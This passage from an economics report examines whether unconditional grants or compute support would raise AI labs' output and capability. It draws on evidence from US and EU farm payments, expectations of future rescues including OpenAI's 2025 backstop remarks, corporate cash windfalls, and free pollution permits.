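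The evidence for how payment types rank by their effect on production is stronger than the evidence for the size of those effects. Goodwin and Mishra found that corn acreage responded about three times as strongly to emergency aid, which the government paid when prices were low, as to fixed payments. OECD's *Evaluating the environmental impact of agricultural policies* finds that payments based on past crop area do the least environmental harm, even when farmers are averse to risk, while price support and subsidies for inputs such as fertiliser do the most. Environmental harm often rises with production, but it is only an indirect measure of it.

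There is less evidence on production-linked payments than this ranking suggests. Bajrami (2024) observes that most researchers since the European reforms have studied decoupled payments, and that few have used modern methods to measure the effects of linked ones.

### Evidence from Europe

European studies find larger effects, although their methods are weaker. Patton, Olagunju and Feng's *Impact of Decoupled Payments on Production* followed livestock farms in Northern Ireland from 2008 to 2016. A 10 percent rise in fixed payments was associated with 2.7 percent more milk, 1.3 percent more beef cows and 2.6 percent more ewes. Patton and colleagues suggest that sheep farmers respond strongly because many barely break even and use the payments to stay in business.

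They tried to isolate the effect of the money by using each farm's payments in earlier years as the instrument. This is less convincing than the soybean rule, because a steadily expanding farm may gain land and payments every year, so its earlier payments would reflect the same expansion as its current ones. The samples were also small, with 58 to 66 farms of each type.

Patton and colleagues then compared the elasticities for payments and market revenue. The payment elasticity was 24 percent of the revenue elasticity in dairy farming and 66 percent in beef farming. They used these percentages as coupling ratios in a model of British agriculture, but that is correct only if a farm's payments and sales are about the same size. For a dairy farm that sells £200,000 of milk and receives £25,000 in payments, a 1 percent rise is £2,000 in sales but only £250 in payments. If the £250 has 24 percent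 of the effect of the £2,000, then a pound of payments has almost twice the effect of a pound of sales. The error is smaller for beef farms, whose sales are closer to their payments.

In the model, ending all fixed payments reduces the number of beef cows in Northern Ireland by 18 percent with a ratio of 0.66, but by only 8 percent with the ratio of 0.30 that the modellers had previously assumed. Patton and colleagues caution that farmers might respond differently to such a large cut than to the small changes in the study's data.

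Sckokai and Moro estimated much smaller effects in a simulation of Italian crop farms, which Boulanger, Philippidis and Urban (2017) review in *Assessing potential coupling factors of European decoupled payments*. The effect of fixed payments on output ranged from 1 percent (maize) to 15 percent (minor cereals) of the effect of an equivalent rise in guaranteed prices. Sckokai and Moro used data from before the payments began, so they had to assume that farmers would behave the same way under the new policy.

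Mennig and Sauer (2023) compared similar crop farms in France and Britain from 2003 to 2008. Britain replaced its production-linked payments with decoupled ones in 2005, while France started a year later and kept as many linked payments as the rules allowed until 2010. According to Eisenmann (2023), who summarised the study for the Technical University of Munich, decoupling made farms more productive, mainly because they gained from larger scale and used more new technology. The farms also branched out into other activities, and their environmental impact stayed about the same.

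The finding suggests that removing production conditions from existing support may help recipients use their resources better. An AI developer that no longer had to spend its support on a particular kind of chip might similarly get more capability from the same budget. The finding doesn't show that total output rose, because productivity here means output relative to the resources a farm uses. It also doesn't show the effect of giving farms new money, because both countries were already paying their farmers.

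### Where the money goes: land values

Bhaskar and Beghin reviewed a decade of research and found many ways decoupled payments can affect production. The effects they could measure were small, except for the effect on land prices.

Land prices rise because a farmer usually needs land to collect the payment. Suppose a field earns a tenant $100 a year before rent, and the government adds an annual payment of $20. Several farmers would now pay up to $120 a year to rent the field, so the owner can raise the rent by the full $20, leaving the tenant with no extra money to expand. Economists say the payment has been *capitalised* when buyers pay more for land because of the future payments that come with it.

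In practice, landowners seldom capture the full payment. Goodwin and Mishra estimated that rents rose by 80 cents for each dollar of fixed payments in the United States. But Kirwan and Roberts, in *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?*, matched subsidies to individual fields and found that landlords captured only 10 to 25 cents of each additional dollar. Tenants kept more of the money if they farmed more land or had rented the same land for longer. Kirwan and Roberts think tenants have some bargaining power because landlords don't have many farmers to choose from.

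The rules of a programme also affect who gains. Until recently, a European farmer needed both eligible land and a separate *entitlement* to collect a payment. Boulanger and colleagues explain that when entitlements were scarcer than land, rents didn't rise because farmers could find eligible land elsewhere. When land was scarcer, landowners captured part of the payment. On average, landowners received only about 6 or 7 percent of the payments in the EU's 15 older member states and 10 percent in the newer ones.

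A cash grant to an AI lab is not tied to a particular asset in this way. But if governments gave money to many labs during a chip shortage, the labs would bid against each other for chips, and much of the money would go to the companies that sell or rent them. A grant of computing time on a public machine would avoid this, unless the government had to buy that time in the same market.

### What farms can and cannot show about AI developers

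The difference between one farm and all farms also applies to AI, since a lab may use its grant to rent chips that another lab would have used. A study of grant recipients alone would miss the other lab's loss. But the comparison with land holds only for a while, because manufacturers can make more chips when prices are high.

Researchers would also face the same selection problem. Funders choose labs they expect to do well, so a recipient's later success is weak evidence that the grant helped. A better test would need something like the soybean rule. For example, if a government gave free compute to labs that had worked in some field five years earlier, researchers could compare them with similar labs that narrowly failed to qualify.

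The size of the farm effects probably doesn't apply to AI developers. Farmers respond weakly even to support that rewards production, because they can't easily find more land and crops take a season to grow. A developer with access to chips can expand much faster. The coupling ratio accounts for this difference by comparing a grant with revenue for the same recipient, but farm estimates of the ratio are too inconsistent to provide a figure for AI.

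Farm payments were also small relative to the recipients' businesses, at about 9 percent of crop value in Weber and Key's sample, and farmers could expect them every year. A single grant to a young AI lab can exceed everything the lab has earned. None of the farm studies covers recipients whose resources suddenly doubled, so they can't show whether the response stays proportional for grants that large.

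Most of the farmers in these studies could probably borrow. Gerlt and colleagues report that debts averaged only 19 percent of assets in Goodwin and Mishra's sample, and land makes good collateral. Goodwin and Mishra's failure to find a stronger response among indebted farms is therefore weak evidence about a start-up with no collateral or profits. An established developer with plenty of cash is much more like a commercial farm in Iowa, so the farm evidence gives some reason to expect a grant to have a small effect on it.

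## Policy history: expected future payments, rescues and lobbying

The benchmark assumed that a lab's actions today don't affect its future support. American farmers had good reason to think their own actions could affect their future payments, because Congress kept changing the payments. A farmer who expected another change could gain by planting more. Hendricks and Sumner point out in *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply* that most estimates of how payments affect farming, including those of Goodwin and Mishra and of Weber and Key, don't separate this motive from the others.

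### Fixed payments that did not stay fixed

When Congress created the fixed payments in 1996, crop prices were high and most people expected them to stay high. The payments were to start at $5.6 billion a year and fall gradually to $4 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2001). But by mid-1998 many prices had begun to drop sharply. Congress added about $5.7 billion of emergency aid that October and another $8.7 billion a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Economic Relief and Policy Issues in the 106th Congress*.

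Chite (2000), in *Emergency Funding for Agriculture*, counts nearly $27 billion of emergency money for fiscal years 1999 to 2001. The fixed payments scheduled for those years under the 1996 law totaled about $14.7 billion. A farmer who planned only on the scheduled payments would have underestimated the total by well over half.

In 2002 Congress made part of the emergency aid permanent by paying farmers whenever prices were low. It also allowed the recalculation mentioned earlier, known as *base updating*. This changed a farm's *base acres*, the number of acres on which the government pays. For example, a farm with 70 base acres of corn and 10 of wheat could add 20 of soybeans if it had planted that many on average between 1998 and 2001. *Economic Analysis of Base Acre and Payment Yield Designations* (Young, Skully and colleagues, 2005) found that landowners generally chose the options that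 promised the largest payments.

Congress ended the fixed payments in 2014, but base acres still determine how much a farmer collects under the programmes that pay when prices or revenues fall. The 2014 law let farmers reallocate base acres among crops but not add any. The budget law of July 2025 created up to 30 million new base acres. *Estimated Additional Base Acres Under OBBBA for Crop Year 2026* (Turner, 2026) describes this as the first net expansion since 2002. A farm qualifies if its average planted acreage from 2019 to 2023 exceeded its existing base, counting a limited acreage of crops that the programmes don't cover.

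Eligible land exceeded the national cap, so the Department of Agriculture cut every new allocation by 3.69 percent (Ohio's Country Journal, *USDA directs $594 million to Ohio through farm safety net*, 2026). That implies about 31 million eligible acres, well below the 39.9 million that Turner had estimated. Zulauf, Schnitkey and Paulson (2025) point out in *The New Base Acre Provisions in the 2025 Farm Bill* that the farms that gained least had planted about as much as their base. They also expect Congress eventually to add base for the acres above the cap and think base may one day cover all American cropland, so farmers who share that view have a reason to keep planting.

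### What one more bushel is worth

Suppose a soybean farmer receives 44 cents a year for each bushel in her base. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the government will soon recalculate the base from her average harvest over four years, and that the new payments will last six years. If she grows one more bushel in one of those four years, her average rises by a quarter of a bushel, and an update would raise her payment by 11 cents a year. With a 40 percent chance of an update, the extra bushel is worth 4.4 cents a year, or about 26 cents over the six years.

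In general, if r is the payment per unit, δ the chance of an update, n the number of years in the average and T the number of years the new payments last, one more unit is worth an additional

δ·r·T/n

This has the same effect on the marginal decision as a subsidy of that size on each unit sold, even though the farmer's current payment is fixed.

Under the 2002 law, the government paid on only 85 percent of base acres, which lowers the bonus from 26 cents to about 22. If the new payments begin three years after the harvest and the interest rate is 5 percent, they are worth about 17 cents at harvest. That is a little over 3 percent of a soybean price of $5 a bushel. A farmer who raises output by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue per bushel would grow about 1 percent more.

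The extra bushel also has to come from extra land to raise the fixed payment. In 2002, farmers could update their yields only for the payments that depended on low prices, so growing more on the same field with more fertiliser would not have raised a farmer's fixed payment.

The incentive could be much larger for compute. Suppose a public computing centre gives a lab a fixed allocation this year, but may give it one free hour next year for every two hours of its total use this year. If the lab thinks there is a 40 percent chance of this, each additional hour it uses brings it an average of 0.2 free hours next year. That works like a 20 percent discount, so the benchmark lab would buy about 156 units instead of 100. The centre could prevent this by using only records from before it announced the scheme, but labs would have to believe that it would never switch to newer records.

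### How strongly farmers responded

In 2005, researchers asked farmers in Iowa and Mississippi whether they expected another base update. *Decoupled Farm Payments and Expectations for Base Updating* (Coble, Miller and Hudson, 2008) reports that the farmers put the chance at about 40 percent on average, but that fewer than 17 percent said they had adjusted their acreage or yields because of this expectation. For acreage alone, Hendricks and Sumner give figures of about 4 percent for Iowa farmers, 10.2 percent for Mississippi soybean farmers and 15.7 percent for Mississippi cotton farmers. The survey can't show how much land the farmers who acted had added.

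An experiment by McIntosh, Shogren and Dohlman (2007) gave a less clear result. Participants divided tokens between a subsidised crop and an unsubsidised one. Bhaskar and Beghin (2008), in *Decoupled farm payments and the Role of Base Updating under uncertainty*, report that the possibility of a base update raised the share of tokens given to the subsidised crop by about 8 percent. Hendricks and Sumner report that the experiment found no statistically significant effect. Both reports may be right if the 8 percent increase was not statistically significant. Participants also knew that the programme might end, which made building up a larger base less attractive.

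Bhaskar and Beghin simulated a corn farmer with 1,000 acres who chooses how much to plant each year from 2002 to 2006. If she is certain that her base will be updated, she plants up to 6 percent more. If the chance is 50 percent, she plants up to 4 percent more. The effect is strongest when prices are low enough to trigger additional payments, because a larger base then brings in more money.

Even these small figures are probably too high, because the simulated farmer grows only corn. A real farmer in Iowa usually has to give up soybeans to plant more corn, and so loses future soybean payments. From 2014 to 2023, payments averaged $14 a year per base acre of corn and $5 per base acre of soybeans, according to Zulauf and colleagues. At those rates, switching an acre from soybeans to corn before an update would add only $9 a year in payments. When Hendricks and Sumner included both crops in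 their model, farmers who expected an update planted slightly more corn and slightly fewer soybeans. Similarly, an AI lab with a fixed number of chips would not increase its next allocation by moving chips between research and customers if both uses counted equally.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Decoupled Direct Payments Under Base Acreage and Yield Updating Uncertainty*, Peckham and Kropp (2010) found that Midwestern farms with larger decoupled payments spent more per acre on agricultural chemicals. These farmers may have been trying to raise their yields before an update, or they may have had better land and received larger payments because of it. The Economic Research Service's 2005 analysis of landowners' choices found that base acres often differed from what farmers planted in a given year. The agency took this as a sign that farmers largely saw the payments as cash, separate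 from production decisions.

### The cotton ruling

In the *Upland Cotton* case, which Brazil brought in 2002, the American payments failed the WTO's green-box test because of the ban on growing fruit and vegetables. They did not fail because of base updating, although the test requires a fixed base period.

The test has five conditions, which Bhaskar and Beghin list in their earlier review. Governments must set eligibility by clear criteria such as income or past production in a fixed base period. The payment amount must not depend on the type or volume of production, on prices, or on the land, labor and other inputs the farmer uses in any year after that period. The farmer must not have to produce anything to receive the payment.

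The United States argued that the ban didn't tie the payment to production, since a farmer could obey it by leaving the land idle. A WTO panel disagreed in 2004, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding in 2005. If a farmer keeps her payment when she grows corn but loses it when she grows melons, the amount depends on the type of production.

Failing the legal test did not mean that the payments had a large effect. The panel found that subsidies linked to low prices had significantly lowered the world price of cotton, but it made no such finding about the fixed payments. Linking a payment to production can also discourage production. If a funder withdrew a compute grant from any lab that trained a model above a certain size, the grant would fail the cotton test even though the condition was meant to restrain capability.

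### Emergency aid after the harvest

The government has recently returned to large-scale emergency aid. It paid farmers $9.3 billion through a programme that Congress ordered in the American Relief Act of 2025 (USDA, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump announced another $12 billion after farm groups and Republican lawmakers from farm states asked for help (KSL, *USDA details $12B farm aid package favoring rice, cotton*). In October 2026, he added $8 billion to help with fuel costs. Peng and Westcott, in *Trump announces $8 billion fuel aid for US farmers*, note that farmers traditionally vote Republican and that the announcement came shortly before the midterm elections.

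The government called both Trump packages "one-time" payments. Each pays crop farmers for the acres they planted that year, so they get nothing for idle land. The December package paid $132.89 an acre for rice, $44.36 for corn and $30.88 for soybeans. The fuel payments are smaller, at $11.70 an acre for corn, according to KSAL's *Payment Rates for Harvest Fuel Relief Program Released*.

The government announced each package after planting, so it could have influenced that year's crop only if farmers had expected it. For a farmer who hadn't, the payment was unconditional in effect, because she could no longer change how much she would receive. But if she now thinks there is an even chance of another payment like the one in December, each acre of corn she plants next spring is worth about $22 more to her, which links the expected payment to production.

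A funder who rescues AI labs in proportion to their spending would create the same incentive. How much labs responded would depend on how likely they thought another rescue was, and the farm surveys suggest that many recipients might not act on such a guess.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied what happens when companies expect to be rescued. He observed that state-owned companies in socialist economies could overspend for years because the government covered their losses. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. A company with a hard budget constraint has to stop when its money runs out, so it is more careful about which projects it starts.

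Governments may rescue companies even when they don't want a reputation for doing so. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why in 1995. Suppose a funder gives labs $10 million each for projects that look alike. A good project needs no more money and earns $13 million. A poor one needs another $10 million and then earns $14 million. The poor project loses $6 million overall, so the funder would not have knowingly started it. But once the first $10 million is spent, the funder does better by spending another $10 million to earn $14 million. Founders who enjoy running a large project can predict this, so they apply even if they know their project is poor.

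The funder would do better if it could convince founders in advance that it would refuse a second payment. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, dividing finance among many small lenders can make that refusal believable. A small lender can't afford the second payment, and it has less reason to watch a project closely if a new lender will share the earnings. If weaker oversight cuts the poor project's earnings to $9 million, nobody will put in another $10 million. But small lenders may also turn away good projects that take a long time.

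An expected rescue can also lead a lab to make a larger commitment. Suppose a lab must sign either a small or a large compute contract before it knows whether demand will be strong or weak, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The government will cover losses above $2 billion because it fears the disruption a larger failure would cause. The table shows what the owners gain or lose.

| Contract | Strong demand | Weak demand, no rescue | Average, no rescue | Average, certain rescue |
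|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $3 billion | −$2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Large | $8 billion | −$12 billion | −$2 billion | $3 billion |

The owners prefer the small contract if they expect no rescue, but switch to the large one if they think the chance of a rescue is above 50 percent. A guaranteed rescue would cost the government $5 billion on average. If the government gave the lab $5 billion unconditionally, the average payoff from each contract would rise by $5 billion, so the owners would still choose the small one. As in the earlier example of a lab near failure, money a lab already has can make it more careful, while money it gets only if it fails makes it less careful.

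Because of limited liability, a rescue may mainly protect lenders. Suppose a lender thinks a lab has a 10 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing. The lender must charge about 11 percent interest to break even, but only about 5 percent if it expects the government to repay the loan half the time the lab fails. The lab then has a reason to borrow more, since each extra dollar of debt carries the same implicit subsidy. A government guarantee on a developer's loans is therefore production-linked support, even if the government never has to pay.

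### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, brought this idea into public debate when she said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped to finance its chips with help from banks, private equity and perhaps governments. She mentioned a federal "backstop" or guarantee, which would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same equity. Later that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had muddied the point.

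Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions, and that other companies would carry on if OpenAI failed. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He also said he didn't think anyone had been asking for a bailout.

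Altman had caused some of the suspicion himself. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort for AI. He later said he had meant catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not companies that had built too many data centres.

These statements show that OpenAI's finance chief saw how a federal guarantee could help the company borrow. They don't show that the company expected one, or that it signed larger contracts as a result. Some people suspect it did because its commitments were so large. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when annual revenue was running at around $20 billion. But a company that was very optimistic about demand would also have signed large contracts. Internal forecasts that included a rescue would be much better evidence, as would a rise in the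 interest rates that lenders charge large developers, but not small ones, after a government refuses to help.

### Can a government refuse?

Sacks's statement gave developers a reason not to count on a rescue, but it did not bind him or any later government. The 1996 farm law was a much firmer commitment. It set a schedule of declining payments over seven years, but Congress began adding to the payments after two years. In September 2008, the American government let the bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

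The reason Sacks gave may matter more than the promise. If a failing lab's customers can easily move to a rival, letting it close does little damage, so a government's refusal to rescue it is easier to believe. But this reasoning applies only when one company fails. If demand for AI fell short across the industry, the rivals would be in trouble too, and so might the banks and chipmakers that depended on them. Developers and lenders could reasonably expect help in that case, even if they believed the government would let a single lab fail. The government had also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel a few months earlier, so direct support for a technology company was conceivable.

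A rescue doesn't have to reward the people who made the risky decision. When the government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost nearly everything and the chief executive had to leave. If AI founders expect the same treatment, a possible rescue gives them little reason to sign larger contracts. Their lenders may still charge them lower interest, unless the government makes the lenders take losses too.

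### Lobbying for support

OpenAI has openly asked for other kinds of support. In October 2025, a week before Friar's remarks, it wrote to the White House science office to propose extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and power grid equipment. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Most of this would be production-linked support. The letter is good evidence that a leading developer wanted public money to help it expand, but it contains no request for a rescue.

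Unconditional grants can also encourage lobbying. A lab that can raise its chance of receiving $1 billion by one percentage point should be willing to spend up to $10 million trying. Competition for grants can therefore divert some money from compute and research. If politicians favor companies that employ many people or plan large data centres, labs also have a reason to grow before the decision, much as farmers might plant more before a base update.

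OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. These totals cover lobbying on all issues, including regulation, so they don't measure how much it spent seeking support. They are also tiny compared with its spending on compute, so even if all the money had gone into asking for subsidies, it would have had almost no direct effect on the company's research budget. A successful request could have a much larger effect, particularly if it led the company to expect the next one to succeed too.

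## Studies of firms that received cash windfalls or free pollution permits

A company that wins a lawsuit over an abandoned product gets money that doesn't depend on what it now makes, and it has little reason to expect a second award. Studies of such windfalls therefore avoid the problem of expected future payments, which complicates the farm evidence. Free pollution permits are less like a one-time gift because governments usually issue them every year, but they let economists compare a fixed allocation with one that depends on the firm's output.

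### Firms that won lawsuits

*What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studies 11 American companies that won large lawsuit awards with almost no bearing on their current business. The 11 came from a sample of 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits between 1980 and 1986. DASA, for example, won $8 million from AT&T over telephone products it no longer made. The median award, after tax and legal fees, equalled 22 percent of the firm's assets.

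In the benchmark, these firms would have saved the money or returned it to shareholders instead of expanding. The table shows what they actually did, compared in most rows with the years before the award. The medians don't add up to 100 percent because each comes from a different firm and the firms also borrowed.

| Change after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Total acquisitions over about four years | 101% |
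| Additional cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Additional share repurchases | 15% |
| Additional long-term debt | 15% |
| Rise in annual capital spending | 6% |
| Rise in dividends | 0% |

Firms in trouble tended to buy businesses they knew little about. DASA bought oil wells and a credit-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. This fits Jensen's argument that managers with spare cash prefer growth to paying shareholders. Managers may also have feared a takeover, since the three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Buying a company mostly changes who owns it, so an AI lab that spent a grant on a competitor would raise its own capability far more than the industry's.

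The awards also paid for closures. Four of the 11 firms discontinued at least one business in the two years before the award, and ten did in the two years after it. Closing a business can be expensive, and one firm's bill for cleaning up its uranium operations was about half its award. An AI lab might similarly use a grant to pay to shut down a failing product, which would free its engineers and chips for other work.

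One firm, the mechanical equipment maker Jamesbury, behaved as if it had been short of cash. It began building a new plant and raised its annual capital spending by more than twice its award. Its market value also rose by more than the award, which suggests investors approved. But Blanchard and colleagues calculate that Jamesbury would have been worth more three years later if it had put its investment money in a bank account.

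The main doubt is whether the results apply to other firms, since the study covered only 11 and most had poor prospects. Investors valued the median firm at 52 cents per dollar of assets on its books, which suggests that they expected little from further investment. Blanchard and colleagues also compared each firm with its own past instead of with similar firms that won nothing, so some of the acquisitions might have happened anyway. Their estimate of the waste also depends heavily on the measure used. By one measure, the median firm lost $31 million through its investments over three years, but by another it lost almost nothing.

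### Companies that suddenly lost cash

If a company's investment depends on its cash, it should invest less after losing cash. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, many oil companies had less money for their other businesses. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) compared the non-oil units of these companies with the median firm in each unit's industry. The units cut their investment significantly more than the median firms did, and the cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

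Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, puts the average cut in a unit's investment at 1.46 percent of its sales but doubts that a shortage of cash caused it. Of the 26 companies in the study, six had higher cash flow in 1986 than in 1985, and seven others cut total investment by more than their cash flow fell. DuPont's cash flow rose by over $750 million while its capital spending fell by $309 million. As a group, the companies increased their cash and securities by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion, and over half of them bought back shares. Only two looked short of finance, and both had probably been short the year before.

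Schnure's evidence suggests that most of these companies weren't short of finance, but it doesn't show that cash had no effect. Managers might base a division's budget on what the company earned that year, even with billions in the bank. The subsidised units would then lose funding first, as Lamont found. But Schnure disputes that these units had been overspending. Only 13 percent of the non-oil units invested more than their pretax income in 1985, compared with 69 percent of companies in the same industries.

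Pension law provides a cleaner test because the payments it requires can jump without a sudden change in a company's business prospects. An American company that promises fixed pensions must pay more into its pension fund when the fund falls too far short of what it owes, and the required payment rises sharply at certain thresholds. In 2006 the economist Joshua Rauh used these rules to estimate that companies cut capital spending by roughly 60 to 70 cents for each dollar they had to contribute. The effect was clearest among companies that seemed to have trouble raising money.

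The main objection to this result is that it came from a small group of companies that had badly underfunded pensions and differed sharply from the rest, as Tor-Erik Bakke and Toni Whited showed in 2012. When they looked only at companies near a threshold, they found no effect on capital spending but did find effects on hiring and on research and development (R&D). A study of equipment and buildings alone could therefore miss much of a grant's effect on an AI lab, which also spends heavily on researchers.

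Shareholders bear part of the cost of pension payments. *Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures* (2013) found that large British companies paid much lower dividends when they had to contribute more to their pension funds. Contributions had a stronger effect on both dividends and investment under the stricter funding rules that applied from 2004. Franzoni's *Underinvestment vs. overinvestment* found that share prices fell more after such contributions at companies that looked short of finance, apparently because investors expected these companies to give up worthwhile projects.

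A gift might have a smaller effect than a loss of the same size, because a company that can't pay its bills has to cut spending immediately, while one that receives a windfall can save it until it finds a good project.

### Does investment that follows cash flow prove a shortage?

Windfalls unrelated to a firm's prospects are rare, so economists often study ordinary profits instead. In 1988 Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen grouped 422 manufacturers by the share of profits they paid out as dividends. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the 49 companies that paid out the smallest share. Fazzari and his co-authors took this as evidence of a financing constraint, since a company that can't easily raise outside money has good reason to keep its profits.

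In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, Kaplan and Zingales examined the annual reports of the same 49 companies from 1970 to 1984. They judged that the companies could have invested more in 85 percent of those years. Hewlett-Packard, one of the companies, told shareholders in 1982 that paying for its own growth had never held it back. Investment also followed cash flow more closely at the companies that seemed least constrained. The link was twice as strong among companies that could always comfortably pay their interest as among the others.

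Kaplan and Zingales also showed that theory doesn't predict a stronger link at more constrained companies. In their model, a company with W dollars of its own invests I and earns F(I). Raising the other I − W from outsiders adds a cost C(I − W), so the company invests until

F′(I) = 1 + C′(I − W)

From this it follows that the share of one more dollar of its own cash that it invests is

dI/dW = C″/(C″ − F″)

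Suppose the company is the benchmark lab, which earns $20√I million from an investment of $I million. The first dollar it raises from outside costs $1, and each additional dollar costs one cent more for every $1 million already raised.

| The lab's own cash | Its investment | Share of the next dollar it invests |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $47 million | 39% |
| $50 million | $70 million | 54% |
| $99 million | $99 million | 66% |
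| Over $100 million | $100 million | 0% |

The lab with no cash is the most constrained, yet it invests a smaller share of an additional dollar than the lab with $99 million does. Its return on investment falls quickly at its small scale, so it uses most of the dollar to replace expensive outside money. A funder therefore can't identify the neediest lab by finding the one whose spending follows its income most closely.

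Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*, replied that this model doesn't capture the approach economists use, and that annual reports are a poor way to tell which companies are constrained. The second objection has some merit, because managers seldom like to tell shareholders that they can't raise money. But even if Kaplan and Zingales misjudged some companies, the original method has a more basic problem, which is that good news about a product can raise profits and investment together, even at a company that could borrow all it wants. Economists try to control for this using the company's market value, but that is only a rough measure of its opportunities. Kaplan and Zingales found that a few years of exceptionally fast sales growth largely explained why the low-dividend companies had stood out.

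The same problem would affect a study of AI developers. A lab with a popular new model earns more and buys more chips, but this doesn't show that a gift equal to the extra earnings would lead it to buy more. If a gift did lead a lab to expand, that alone wouldn't show that the lab had been short of money, because its managers might like growth for its own sake.

### Cash in races for drug patents

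A company's cash might also affect its rivals. Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, studied American drug and medical patents from 1975 to 1999, using the financial records of listed companies. In the model they tested, companies with more cash do more research because they need less outside funding.

Companies racing for the most frequently cited patents of 1995 to 1999 had an average 8 percent chance of winning. An increase in cash of one standard deviation raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in total assets, which a company can use as collateral, doubled the chance. In the late 1990s, a company with twice as much cash as another also spent about twice as much on R&D, after adjusting for other differences.

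Schroth and Szalay also conclude that a company is less likely to win when its rivals have more cash. But this follows from their formula, in which a company's chance of winning is its score divided by the total score of everyone in the race. If two companies each have a score of 1, each has an even chance. If more cash raises one company's score to 1.5, its chance rises to 60 percent and its rival's falls to 40 percent, even if the rival does as much research as before. If both companies' cash doubled, neither chance would change. The result is about who wins, so it can't show whether more cash in the industry brings more discoveries.

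It also leaves open whether a rival responds to a richer competitor by spending more or less. Companies in the same race tended to have similar R&D budgets, but this could be because they reacted to each other or because a promising field of medicine attracted money from all of them.

The main reason for doubt is that the cash wasn't a windfall. Schroth and Szalay partly address this by predicting each company's cash from its finances two and three years earlier and from its rivals' characteristics. But a company with a promising drug may have started saving for it long before it applied for the patent. The records also include only the winner of each race, so Schroth and Szalay had to predict which other companies took part. They expect cash to matter even more for private companies and start-ups, which aren't in their data.

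### Why a fixed allocation of permits should not change output

Under a cap-and-trade programme, a government limits total pollution and issues a matching number of permits. A plant must hand over one permit for each tonne it emits, and it can buy or sell permits. Suppose a power plant produces q units of electricity at a cost of c(q) and sells them at a price p. It emits e tonnes per unit, permits cost t each, and the government gives it A permits for free. Its profit is

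p·q − c(q) − t·(e·q − A)

so it expands until

p = c′(q) + t·e

The free permits drop out of this condition, as the cash grant did in the benchmark, because each permit the plant uses is one it could have sold for t.

If the government instead gives the plant a permits for each unit it produces, A becomes a·q and the condition changes to

p = c′(q) + t·(e − a)

When a plant receives free permits in proportion to its output, it gets a subsidy of t·a on every unit, where t is the permit price and a is the number of free permits per unit. For example, if a plant emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour and a permit for one tonne costs €40, each megawatt-hour uses €20 of permits. A fixed gift of 100,000 permits is worth €4 million but doesn't change that €20. An allocation of 0.4 permits per megawatt-hour reduces the net cost to €4, which gives the plant a reason to produce more.

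### What happened in permit markets

European power companies received most of their permits for free when the EU's carbon market began in 2005. Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant (2014) found that Spanish generators still raised their prices by almost the full market value of the permits they used. The generators treated a free permit as something they could sell, which is what the formula predicts.

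Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff (2013) tested the prediction more directly in southern California, which created a permit market in 1994 for industrial plants that emit nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. Plants with more free permits polluted more, which was expected because regulators had based the allocations on past activity. The regulators had also assigned plants at random to one of two permit cycles with different start dates, which let Fowlie and Perloff isolate differences in allocation unrelated to a plant's business. Using those differences, they found no statistically significant effect of free permits on emissions. As with the soybean rule for American farms, the apparent effect disappeared once the comparison used differences in support that recipients hadn't caused.

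Aleksandar Zaklan (2023) studied a much larger change in Europe. In 2013 the EU stopped giving free permits to most power plants, which then had to buy them. Zaklan compared how emissions changed after 2013 at these plants and at plants that were less affected. He found no evidence that losing free permits changed emissions overall.

The main doubt about both studies is that they may have missed a small effect. European permits also cost only roughly €4 to €8 a tonne for several years after 2013, so the plants lost less money than they would have at later prices. Emissions are also only an indirect measure of output, since a plant can change how much it pollutes per unit of output by switching fuel or installing filters.

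Companies did respond when their allocation depended on production. From 2013, a European cement plant received its full allocation only if it had produced at least 50% of its historical output in the previous year. It received half if it had produced between 25% and 50%, a quarter if it had produced between 10% and 25%, and nothing below that. If a full allocation was worth €5 million and a plant was 10,000 tonnes short of the 50% threshold, producing those tonnes would bring it another €2.5 million in permits, or €250 a tonne, far more than the material would sell for. Frédéric Branger and colleagues (2015) found that cement companies raised output at underused plants to reach these thresholds, especially in countries where demand had fallen.

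Many European plants also lost their free permits if they closed, which gave their owners an incentive to keep loss-making plants running. Farmers have the same incentive when lump-sum payments go only to farms that are still operating.

### Which case an AI developer resembles

Free pollution permits mostly fit the neutral benchmark because they have a daily market price and a plant's owner can sell any the plant doesn't need. The owner of a large power plant can usually borrow too, and being richer doesn't let the owner sell much more electricity from it. Managers have far more choice over how to use a lawsuit award. They can spend it on a new business or their own pay, and shareholders may not find out for years whether they spent it well.

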